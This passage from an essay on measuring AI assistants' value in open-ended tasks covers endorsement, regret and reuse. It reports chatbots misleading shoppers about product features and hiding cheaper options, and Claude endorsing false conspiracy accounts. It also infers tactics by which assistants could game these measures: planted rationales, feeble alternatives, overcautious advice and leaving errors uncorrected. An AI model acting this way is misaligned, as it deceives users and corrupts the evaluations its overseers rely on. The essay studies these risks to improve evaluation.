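The left side is how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory, judged by the preferences she holds at the end. It is high if she would then prefer a "readily available revision" of what happened. The right side is the tolerance that her dissatisfaction must stay below.

Because τ covers the whole interaction, the user can object to how she got a result as well as to the result. She might like her plan but wish she hadn't had to answer forty questions to get it. The requirement uses only her final preferences, so it also works when she had no earlier desire. This suits open tasks, but it means a system could pass by changing her preferences until she approved of whatever it had done. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on how far and how fast the system may shift preferences compared with a baseline, and one against increasing the factual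 errors on which preferences rest.

They acknowledge that the formula leaves important choices to whoever applies it, including how to elicit the dissatisfaction and how to combine different layers of preference, such as a wish for comfort now and a long-standing commitment to spend more time with one's parents. Two other gaps matter a great deal in practice.

The first is which revisions count as readily available. Suppose researchers ask a participant to rate her plan and some alternatives out of 10. Her dissatisfaction is the number of points by which the best alternative beats her plan, and the researchers set the tolerance at 1. She gives her plan a 7. If the only alternative is a nicer hotel, which she rates 7.5, her dissatisfaction is 0.5 and the plan passes. If they also show her a walking holiday and she rates it 9, her dissatisfaction is 2 and the same plan fails. Almost any plan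 would fail if researchers counted every conceivable revision, but counting only those she thinks of herself would reward an assistant for not telling her about better options.

The second is T, the horizon. For simplicity, Kanwal and Tran use a single fixed date, but they mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead. The date also affects which revisions are available. A participant can change everything about her month before she books it, but less once she has bought nonrefundable flights. Her measured dissatisfaction could therefore fall even if the plan hasn't improved.

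### How to ask

A researcher who uses the definition has to decide when to ask, what to disclose, which alternatives to show and how to phrase the question.

Researchers should wait for the mood of the conversation to fade before asking whether the user endorses the result. Two weeks seems reasonable for a holiday plan, since the preference shifts that Simon and colleagues observed had faded within a week. But researchers must ask while the user can still change the result, which for an essay means before the writer submits it, even if only a day is left. Asking twice, say after one week and after two, would show whether people's answers are settling. If the answers conflict, researchers should report both, because the theories above don't show that the later one is always better.

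Before asking participants whether they endorse the plan, the researchers should give each one a short factual account of it, including its full cost, its travel times and any clash with dates she has given them. The researchers should write the account themselves, because the assistant could use it to promote the plan again, and they should use the same format for both groups. The account should also mark which ideas came from the assistant, because a participant who has come to think of sailing as her own idea may feel differently once she sees that the assistant suggested it.

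The alternatives should include keeping the plan, changing part of it and starting again. If the researchers add other complete plans, they should choose them by the same rule for both groups, fixed in advance. Otherwise their choice of plans could favor either assistant. Revising also has to be easy, because a participant who must spend another hour with the assistant to change one week of the plan may keep it to avoid the work.

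Participants could be asked, "Knowing this, would you keep the plan, change it or drop it?", with the three answers in random order. This is more neutral than "Do you still stand by your plan?", which is a poor question because it invites people to be consistent. Before answering, participants could write down what they would be giving up and how the plan might look to a friend. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses language models to guide this kind of reflection, cites consumer research in which people's stated preferences were more stable after they considered trade-offs or other perspectives. Stability is only mild evidence of quality, because people can also stick to a mistake.

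The researchers also need to decide beforehand what counts as endorsement. A participant who changes one hotel in her travel plan has presumably endorsed it, but one who keeps only the return flight has not.

### Defending choices they had not made

Asking people for the reasons behind an endorsement is a risky way to check it, as an experiment from Lund University in Sweden shows. A researcher showed each participant photographs of two young women and asked which face they found more attractive. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the two women equally attractive. In some trials the researcher used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had not chosen, and then asked them to explain their choice.

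Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, reported that people failed to notice when the face they had chosen was conspicuously switched for another, and still gave reasons for choosing the face in front of them. These reasons were as emotional, detailed and confident as the ones they gave for faces they had chosen. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it.

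The effect extends beyond faces. The Lund group later switched samples of food and drink after people had tasted or smelled them, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which extends the method to investments and pensions, notes that many people miss such switches even when experimenters account for attention, engagement in the task and social pressure.

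When a participant fluently explains why a quiet month suits her, she may be working out a reason from the plan in front of her, so the interviewer learns little about why she chose it.

It is less clear whether choice blindness discredits the endorsement itself. If a person stands by a photograph she rejected a minute ago, her approval can't be a report of that earlier choice. But she might have found the two faces about equally attractive and been content with either. The same could be true of someone planning a free month. Her endorsement would then be sincere, but she would also have endorsed a different plan, much as Mary would have endorsed either kind of insurance.

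Researchers could estimate how common this is by using the same method. Before asking for an endorsement, they could show each participant a summary of her plan with one substantial change, such as a week in the mountains instead of a week by the sea, and ask whether the summary is correct. They would have to correct the change immediately afterwards. People who notice it at least remember what they chose, so their endorsement deserves more weight. Missing it could indicate a poor memory or a weak preference, and either would be a reason to treat the endorsement more cautiously.

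### Liking an option more after choosing it

Choosing something can also raise a person's opinion of it. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the classic test of this in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists first explained the change as a way to reduce *dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, or as people inferring what they like from their own behavior.

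In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides information that the first ratings did not. Suppose a woman rates two holidays 5 out of 8, but one is really worth 5.5 to her and the other 4.5. She will tend to choose the one she values more. When she rates them again, her new answers will on average be close to 5.5 and 4.5. The chosen holiday seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, although her preferences haven't changed.

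One remedy is a comparison group that rates every item twice before choosing. The experimenter then sorts the items by what each person later chose. The choice can't have caused any change between this group's two ratings, so any gap that opens between chosen and rejected items must come from imprecise ratings. Only the additional widening in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second is evidence that choosing changes preferences.

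The critique weakened the older experiments but did not rule out the effect. In their survey, Kanwal and Tran link the effect mainly to weak or uncertain preferences but conclude that dissonance still contributes. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices had lasting effects on how the brain represented the options' value. These findings are in tension with the quick fading that Simon and colleagues found, so it is unclear whether two weeks is long enough for the effect of choosing to wear off.

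Both explanations apply to AI assistants. If people who chose a sketch endorse the resulting plan more often, the choice may have revealed which sketch suited them, in which case the assistant has helped. Or choosing may have made them fonder of whatever they picked.

### Reasons supplied by the assistant

An assistant can raise endorsement without improving the result by giving the user a reason to approve of it. Suppose the plan ends with the line "This suits you because you recover best in quiet places." When the researchers ask the participant to think about her plan two weeks later, she recalls this reason, which sounds like self-knowledge and may feel like it to her. Thomas's doctor did much the same when he stressed what Thomas had to lose, which gave Thomas a reason to approve of whichever option the doctor favoured.

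An assistant trained on later endorsement could learn to write such rationales. It could also learn to offer one good sketch beside two feeble ones, so that users felt they had chosen, or to encourage an early deposit. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis confirming that people persist with something because they have already invested in it, and a deposit would exploit this tendency.

These tactics are an inference from the experiments on choice and commitment, but researchers could test the one about rationales fairly easily by removing the rationale from a random half of the plans and leaving everything else the same. If endorsement was lower for those plans, the rationales were helping to raise it. Researchers would then need to check whether the rationales were true, because an accurate explanation of why a plan fits someone is useful information rather than a trick.

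A good test would be to find participants whose reason for endorsing a plan turns out to be false, and see whether they reconsider. This would reveal more than comparing the user's words with the transcript, because people often repeat a reason simply because it is a good one. Suppose a user endorses a trip to a village because it is quiet, then learns that it holds a music festival that week. She should reconsider if quiet was her real reason. If she keeps the plan and immediately finds another reason, quiet was probably not why she was committed to it.

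### Y overtakes X

Suppose the researchers follow the procedure above with the two hundred participants two weeks after the conversations, before anyone's month has begun, and everyone answers. In the X group, 55% stand by their plan, compared with 70% in the Y group.

This reverses the satisfaction result, where X did better. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 2 to 28 points, so Y's advantage is probably real but could be quite small.

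Some of the X group's plans probably failed because the factual account exposed an error, such as the clash with the wedding, and the researchers can count those cases. Other X users may have realised, once they had time to think, that they had accepted the first reasonable proposal. Y's users had already turned down two sketches, so they had done some of this thinking before they rated their satisfaction. That would explain why they were a little less pleased on the day and less likely to change their minds afterwards.

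But Y also asked people to choose, and X did not. If choosing made 15 of Y's 100 users stand by plans they would otherwise have dropped, it would account for the whole gap. The researchers could test this with a third group, in which participants rank Y's three sketches and a lottery decides which one Y develops. About a third of the participants would get their favourite by luck. Their plans would suit them as well as the original Y group's plans suited that group, but they would not have picked them. If they endorsed their plans much less often, the act of choosing would be the likely cause. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because ranking is itself a mild form of choice. A third of a group of 100 is also too few people to detect a modest difference.

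The rates also don't show how many people would have endorsed the plan whichever assistant they used. If the two groups are alike, this share is at least 25%, because 55% and 70% add up to 125%. It could be as high as 55%. For these people, endorsement gives no reason to prefer one assistant to the other.

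## Regret after the consequences are known

A participant can read the facts about her plan, still endorse it, and then have a miserable month. For example, she may find that a week alone by the sea makes her lonely, which she couldn't have learned from a list of prices and travel times. Researchers can find out how the month actually went only by surveying her after it ends.

*Felt regret* is a user's later wish to have chosen or acted otherwise. It suits tasks without a target because the user doesn't need to have known in advance what she wanted. She compares the outcome she got with one she might have had if she had chosen differently. But she has to imagine the alternative, and she does so knowing how her actual choice turned out.

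### Regret, disappointment and bad luck

Psychologists distinguish regret from disappointment. Stachowicz and Idzikowska explain in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* that people feel regret when they compare an outcome with what a different choice would have brought, and disappointment when they compare it with what would have happened under different circumstances. People tend to hold themselves responsible when they feel regret and to blame something outside their control when they feel disappointment. If it rains all week, the participant may be disappointed by the weather without thinking she chose badly.

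Regret doesn't always match the outcome. Someone who breaks an ankle while learning to sail may still be glad she tried, and someone who has a pleasant month may regret not spending it with her father. These feelings differ from shortfall regret, which is the calculated gap between the best available option and the one taken.

Because regret is linked to responsibility, it can give researchers the wrong impression of an assistant's performance. If an assistant misleads a user, she may blame it and feel angry rather than regretful, whereas a user who ignored its good advice may feel a great deal of regret.

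Stachowicz and Idzikowska's experiment illustrates the second case. They recruited 366 people through social media and kept 212 after excluding incomplete, unusually fast or slow, and otherwise unsuitable responses. Each person imagined being the main character in three stories, about buying a plane ticket, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The character received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every story ended badly, either because the character followed advice that turned out to be wrong or because they rejected advice that turned out to be right.

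Among people whose character had followed the bad advice, average regret was 4.10 out of 5 for the algorithm and 3.96 for the expert, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Regret was also about 4 when the character had rejected good advice, so an evaluator looking only at overall regret could not have told which advice was bad. Willingness to use the same adviser again was 1.95 out of 5 after following bad advice, but 3.75 after rejecting good advice.

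These results are weak evidence that people regret AI and human advice equally. The losses were imaginary, and people's answers to the two questions that made up the regret score were not very consistent with each other. *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of this consistency, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 for the regret and disappointment scores across the three stories, while values above about 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. Noise this large can easily hide a real difference. Whenever advice was followed in the stories, it was also wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of the advice being wrong.

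### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers have a more established measure. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, developed a five-item questionnaire because they could find no validated way to measure regret after health decisions. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* lists the items. Respondents say how far they agree that:

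1. it was the right decision;
2. they regret the choice;
3. they would make the same choice again;
4. the choice did them a lot of harm;
5. the decision was wise.

Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researcher reverses items 2 and 4, so that a high number always means more regret, and then calculates

score = 25 × (average answer − 1).

Scores range from 0 (no regret) to 100. There is no standard cutoff, but according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat scores above 25 as important regret.

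Two people can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose the participant who broke her ankle strongly agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm, but gives the most favourable answer to every other item. Her five items convert to 0, 0, 0, 100 and 0, so she scores 20. Another participant suffered no harm and would make the same choice again. She neither agrees nor disagrees that she regrets it, and agrees, but not strongly, that it was right and wise. Her items convert to 25, 50, 0, 0 and 25, so she also scores 20. Researchers evaluating an assistant should therefore report the answers to each item as well as the total, so that readers can distinguish bad luck from doubts about the choice.

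Brehaut and colleagues gave the scale to four groups of patients who had faced different decisions, and compared the scores with other measures. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* summarises the results. People with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations between −0.40 and −0.67) and had felt more conflict about it (0.31 to 0.52). One would expect this if the scale works, and it also suggests that regret and dissatisfaction overlap but are not the same. Answers to the scale's items correlated well with each other (alpha of at least 0.80).

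The original validation didn't test whether people gave similar answers when asked again. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this for a translated version in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found acceptable stability, with a coefficient of 0.71. The scale's internal consistency can also be low, with an alpha of only 0.40 in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*. Anyone who uses the scale with an AI assistant's users would need to check its reliability again.

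Researchers would also need to say which decision they mean. A patient who chose surgery knows what "the decision" refers to, but for someone planning a free month, it could mean accepting the plan, going to the sea or asking an AI at all. *Decision Regret Scale*, the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's page for the questionnaire, lets researchers add the specific decision to the wording, so they could ask about "the decision to go ahead with this plan".

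### What people know and when they are asked

People tend to rate a decision as worse if it turned out badly, even when the person deciding had no way to know that it would. This is called *outcome bias*. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of the same medical decisions with different outcomes, and people rated the decisions as better when the patients did well. Similarly, if a magazine rejects the personal essay, the writer may come to regret its restrained tone, although the editor may just have had too many essays that month.

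*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A participant who loses two days to a ferry strike may feel she should have seen it coming. Outcome bias lowers her opinion of the choice, and believing the strike was predictable gives her a reason to blame herself or the assistant.

If researchers randomly assign users to two assistants, bad weather and ferry strikes should affect both groups about equally, so outcome bias will mostly add noise to the comparison. It can still distort the results if one assistant recommends riskier plans, because more of those plans will turn out badly and users may overreact. Researchers can check for this by showing the transcripts and plans to raters who don't know how each month went. If the raters think a plan was sensible but the user regrets it, bad luck is a likely explanation, though the user may also have learned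 something about herself that the raters couldn't know.

The timing of the survey matters too. In research from the mid-1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, whereas their biggest regrets when they look back over their lives tend to be about things they failed to do. They suggested that regrets about actions fade because people often take steps to repair the harm or find something good that came of it. They also suggested that regrets about inaction last because the fears that stopped people from acting seem less serious with time, and because people can keep imagining good things that would have happened if they had acted.

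A survey one week after the free month would therefore probably find regret about an expensive sailing course, while one ten years later might find regret about never having learned to sail. An assistant that encourages people to try things could score worse than a more cautious one in the first survey and better in the second. This is an extrapolation, because Gilovich and Medvec studied people's regrets about their own lives, including large matters such as education, not about plans someone else had drafted. Most evaluations of AI assistants will have to use the early survey, because few developers will wait ten years.

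### Training with simulated hindsight

Waiting even a month for the consequences is too slow for most training, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried simulating them in *RLHS*. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, an evaluator rates advice after seeing a plausible outcome of following it.

They argue that someone who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice influences this prediction. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the right set is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. The shop's chatbot persuades him that a certain set is 90% likely to have 8K, when the true figure is 10%. He expects to gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 by buying it, and rates the chatbot accordingly. On the true odds, he should expect to lose 0.8.

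Liang and colleagues call the customer's own estimate the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* uses the same preferences but takes its picture of the world from a separate predictive model:

foresight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the predictive model

U is the total value to the user of what follows the conversation, with later benefits counting for less, and E[U] is its average over the possible states of the world. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the predictive model. The model's predictions may still be wrong for other reasons.

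The paper also proves that looking further ahead brings the evaluation closer to the full value of the advice. If benefits in each period vary by at most R, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N periods can misstate the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With daily periods, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum error is about 3.1 after 10 days and 0.4 after 30. The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. If a participant's preferences change during the month, she sees more of the consequences by waiting longer but also judges them by a different standard.

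Liang and colleagues tested the method on small chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed one particular feature and chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored each result 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

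After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value to the customer was −0.71. After training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and value was 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, value was still 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulation does not have to be very accurate.

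The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF or one trained with RLHS. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The share who returned it was the "regret rate".

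| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they gave no reason to prefer either chatbot. In hindsight, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's barely moved. Immediate ratings correlated with the value customers received from the RLHS chatbot, which was mostly truthful, but there was no reliable correlation for the RLHF chatbot, which was not.

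These results don't transfer directly to users without a target, because the researchers gave every participant one. A buyer who learned that the television lacked 8K had an obvious reason to return it. For someone planning a free month, a simulator could show three days of rain and a long wait for a bus, but it couldn't predict whether she would mind without a model of preferences she may not have formed yet.

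The regret rate is also only loosely related to felt regret. Returning the product cost nothing, the purchase was imaginary, and the study took about five minutes. A buyer could return a television because the chatbot had lied about it, without blaming himself for the choice. People who bought nothing got no further information, so the study could not detect regret about failing to buy, even when the chatbot had talked someone out of a suitable product.

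When an assistant can influence what people expect, feedback given after the outcome still seems less open to manipulation than feedback given before it. For an open task, developers could use simulated hindsight to check the parts with clear requirements, such as whether the plan stays within budget, and ask real people about the rest after they have experienced the results.

### People who regretted it and people who did not

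*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about regret in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment*, which it defines as a conversation leaving someone with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

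Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each kind of harm. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the second model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, including expressions of regret. The researchers then grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group. Over 95% of the severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, though this is a fairly lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

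Severe potential for each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues consider these lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

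Regret differed between the two kinds of harm. In the first, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and felt the words weren't their own, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the second, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Yet most of these people still believed the false accounts and did not express regret.

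Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs.

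Approval was low for the regretted messages partly because the model often identified these cases by their expressions of regret. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative. As in the sycophancy experiments, people liked responses that served them badly, and here they still approved even after they seemed to have adopted the belief. However, the rated conversations are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as especially good or bad, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the research. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a different response.

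The regretted messages resemble the essay example. The senders accepted a draft, sent it, and only then recognised that it didn't sound like them. A measure taken when they pressed "send" would have counted the draft as a success, but their later regret revealed the mistake. Regret can reveal a mistake only if people discover that something went wrong. A participant who believes the assistant's false claim that the quiet village was the only place she could afford will not regret missing the others.

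### How to lower regret without helping

The simplest way for an assistant to reduce regret is to give cautious advice. It could recommend a popular hotel with free cancellation and leave out a sailing course that some people would love and others would hate. Few people will regret a month planned this way soon afterwards. If Gilovich and Medvec's pattern holds, any regret about what they missed will come later, after the surveys have ended. Cautious advice is appropriate for some people, who are tired and want a safe month. But the assistant is gaming the measure if it withholds suggestions that would suit the user to avoid blame for the ones that go wrong.

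A chatbot can also prevent regret by hiding alternatives, as in an example from Liang and colleagues. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines qualified, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that the $950 machine was the only one with adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome confirmed that the racks were adjustable but included no information about the other machines, so the customer had no reason to be unhappy. The value score was 770/950, or about 0.81, rather than 1 because a cheaper machine qualified, but only the researchers could calculate it.

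An assistant could also lower the user's expectations by saying that free months are usually a let-down and that the important thing is to get through the travel. An ordinary month would then seem like a success. Afterwards it could blame every problem on bad luck, turning some of the user's regret into disappointment, which the score doesn't count. An honest warning about crowds or bad weather would lower expectations too, so researchers should check whether the assistant's warnings were accurate before treating them as manipulation.

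Finally, an assistant could leave false beliefs uncorrected. Suppose it told a participant that an island has no ferries in June, and later finds out that it was wrong. Correcting the mistake might make her regret a decision she was happy with. An assistant trained to minimise regret would have a reason to keep quiet, even if it hadn't lied originally.

Apart from the dishwasher example, these tactics are inferences about what training on regret could encourage. Researchers can guard against some of them by correcting factual errors before asking about regret, and by asking separately whether people regret anything they did, anything they didn't do, and anything they only found out about later. If a user regrets nothing she did but wishes someone had mentioned the sailing course, her answers are useful evidence that the assistant was too cautious.

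### Fifty people who did not reply

Suppose the researchers contact the two hundred participants a month after their time off ends and ask whether they regret following the plan they took from the conversation. In the X group, 90 people reply and 27 (30%) say yes. In the Y group, 60 reply and 12 (20%) say yes.

Y seems to have done better, as it did on endorsement, but the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, even if the people who replied were typical of their groups. The standard error of the gap is √(0.3 × 0.7/90 + 0.2 × 0.8/60), or about 7 points.

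The people who replied may not be typical, and the missing replies are a bigger problem. Ten people in the X group and 40 in the Y group did not reply. X's total could be anywhere from 27 out of 100, if none of the ten regret their plans, to 37, if all of them do. Y's total could be anywhere from 12 to 52.

| | Replies | Regret among replies | Possible regret in the full group |
|---|---|---|---|
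| Assistant X | 90 of 100 | 27 (30%) | 27% to 37% |
| Assistant Y | 60 of 100 | 12 (20%) | 12% to 52% |

Y's range contains all of X's, so the data don't determine which assistant caused less regret. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 comparable at the start, but people chose whether to reply. Some of the 40 in Y's group who didn't reply may be avoiding a survey about a month that went badly. Others may have dropped the plan before the month began and think the question doesn't apply to them, or may have extended their trip because they were enjoying it so much.

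The extremes are unlikely, so it helps to work out how many of Y's missing people would have to regret their plans to erase its lead. If X's ten missing people regret their plans at the same rate as those who replied, X's total is 30. Y would match that if 18 of its 40 missing people (45%) regretted theirs. That is more than twice the rate among the Y users who replied, but not absurd if unhappy people tend to avoid the survey.

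A larger survey with the same pattern of replies would reduce the standard error but leave the ranges just as wide. The researchers would do better to choose 20 of Y's 40 missing people at random and try hard to reach them, with phone calls and payment if necessary. If all 20 answered and 4 regretted their plans, the researchers would estimate 8 among the 40 and a total of 20 out of 100. If 9 regretted their plans, the estimated total would be 30, and Y's apparent advantage would disappear.

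## Reuse and other evidence from behaviour

Forty of Y's users ignored the regret survey, but a log of visits would still show whether they came back to the assistant for something else. *Reuse* covers at least four different behaviours that researchers treat as evidence of value: keeping an output, applying it, sharing it, and returning to the assistant. Developers often group these together as "engagement" or "retention".

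Keeping an output is the weakest evidence, because saving a plan in a folder takes no effort and hardly requires a decision. A participant who sends her plan to her sister might be pleased with it, or she might want to know if it's a mistake.

A user risks more when she acts on an output. Buying the ferry ticket or submitting the essay puts her money or reputation at stake, so she presumably thought the output was good enough at the time. But she acts before she knows the consequences, and some people immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

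By the time users return with a similar task, they have usually learned more. For example, a writer who brings a second essay to the same assistant knows how the first one turned out.

People also return out of habit or dependence. Someone may open the assistant every evening because she always does, or because she no longer feels able to plan a weekend alone. Dependence isn't proof of harm, since people also depend on useful things such as glasses. But her visits no longer reflect a fresh judgment about whether the assistant is good, and in a log they can look the same as the essay writer's.

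### What a choice is supposed to reveal

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, a method known as *revealed preference*. Applied to an assistant, the argument has three premises:

1. The user was free to do something else.
2. The user knew what the options were like.
3. The choice expressed what the user values.

If all three premises hold, the user values what she chose at least as much as what she turned down. The argument doesn't require a target, and the premises are reasonable for a shopper who has tried five brands of coffee and buys one of them again. They are less reasonable when the user formed her preference during a conversation.

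A participant who has spent an hour telling assistant X about her budget and her family may choose to return only to avoid repeating it all to another assistant. Developers could test this by letting users take their history to a rival and counting how many leave.

The second premise is even weaker, because the user may know only the options that the assistant mentioned. Judging the reasons for one plan doesn't help her notice a better plan that the assistant left out, although people do scrutinise the advice they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justifications were bad.

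The third premise can be true without supporting the conclusion developers want. If the participant who discovered sailing through her plan books a course and returns to ask about a second one, her choices express what she now values, but they don't show that sailing suits her better than the other things the assistant might have led her to want.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, similarly say that repeated choices in general may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. They also say that repetition alone does not establish harm, which seems right, since people pick up good tastes from friends and teachers in much the same way.

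### Users who are in two minds

Choices can mislead even when a person's preferences are settled, because people do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this for online platforms such as video feeds. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model the platform aims only to make users happy, so any failure comes from misreading their behaviour.

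Each user has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the latest item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
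- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then goes straight on to the next one without consulting system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first runs until system 2 has had enough. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second phase only system 1 keeps the user there. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

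expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to visit in the first place, and stays away if the expected value is negative.

For example, if W = 1, v = 1.8 and q = 0.8, System 2 wants five items on average and gains 0.8 from each, or 4 in total. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

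| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would choose p = 0.8, where sessions are longest and worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions are always worth nothing to the user when only moreishness varies. If the platform moves p slightly past this point, the user quits, after a long period in which engagement only rose.

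Sessions can also get longer because the user needs more time to do what she came for. If p stays at 0 while v falls to 1.3 and q rises to 0.9, the session doubles to ten items and its value falls from 4 to 3. An assistant that takes ten exchanges to reach a plan it could have reached in five would have this effect without exploiting anyone's impulses. The paper shows that whenever the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must be either more moreish, or both slower and less valuable per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works fairly well.

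The paper suggests several ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. The platform can ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did. It can check whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer, and measure how many people visit as well as how long they stay. It can also insert breaks, because users who still want more will carry on afterwards, while those kept there only by system 1 will tend to leave.

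Applying the model to assistants takes some caution, because a person who has to write each prompt has more chances to stop than someone watching videos on autoplay. The model still suggests that return visits are better evidence than long sessions, because system 2 decides whether to visit. But a visit only has to be worth more than whatever else the user would have done.

Users in the model also form no habits, and nothing they see changes what system 2 wants. When a user has no target, the conversation may shape system 2's preferences as well. Her careful decision to return would then partly reflect the assistant's influence.

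### Following advice without feeling better

Following advice takes more effort than reading it, so it might be a better sign that the advice was valuable. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who get advice from a chatbot follow it and end up better off. The team, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it.

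The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight were about the person's chosen topic and covered every combination of three features: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific actions or general advice, and whether it had access to the person's background and answers. The ninth was a control conversation about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants completed a follow-up two to three weeks later.

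By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The rate was still 62% among people who had rated their problem as very severe. People were about as likely to follow riskier or more demanding advice as trivial advice.

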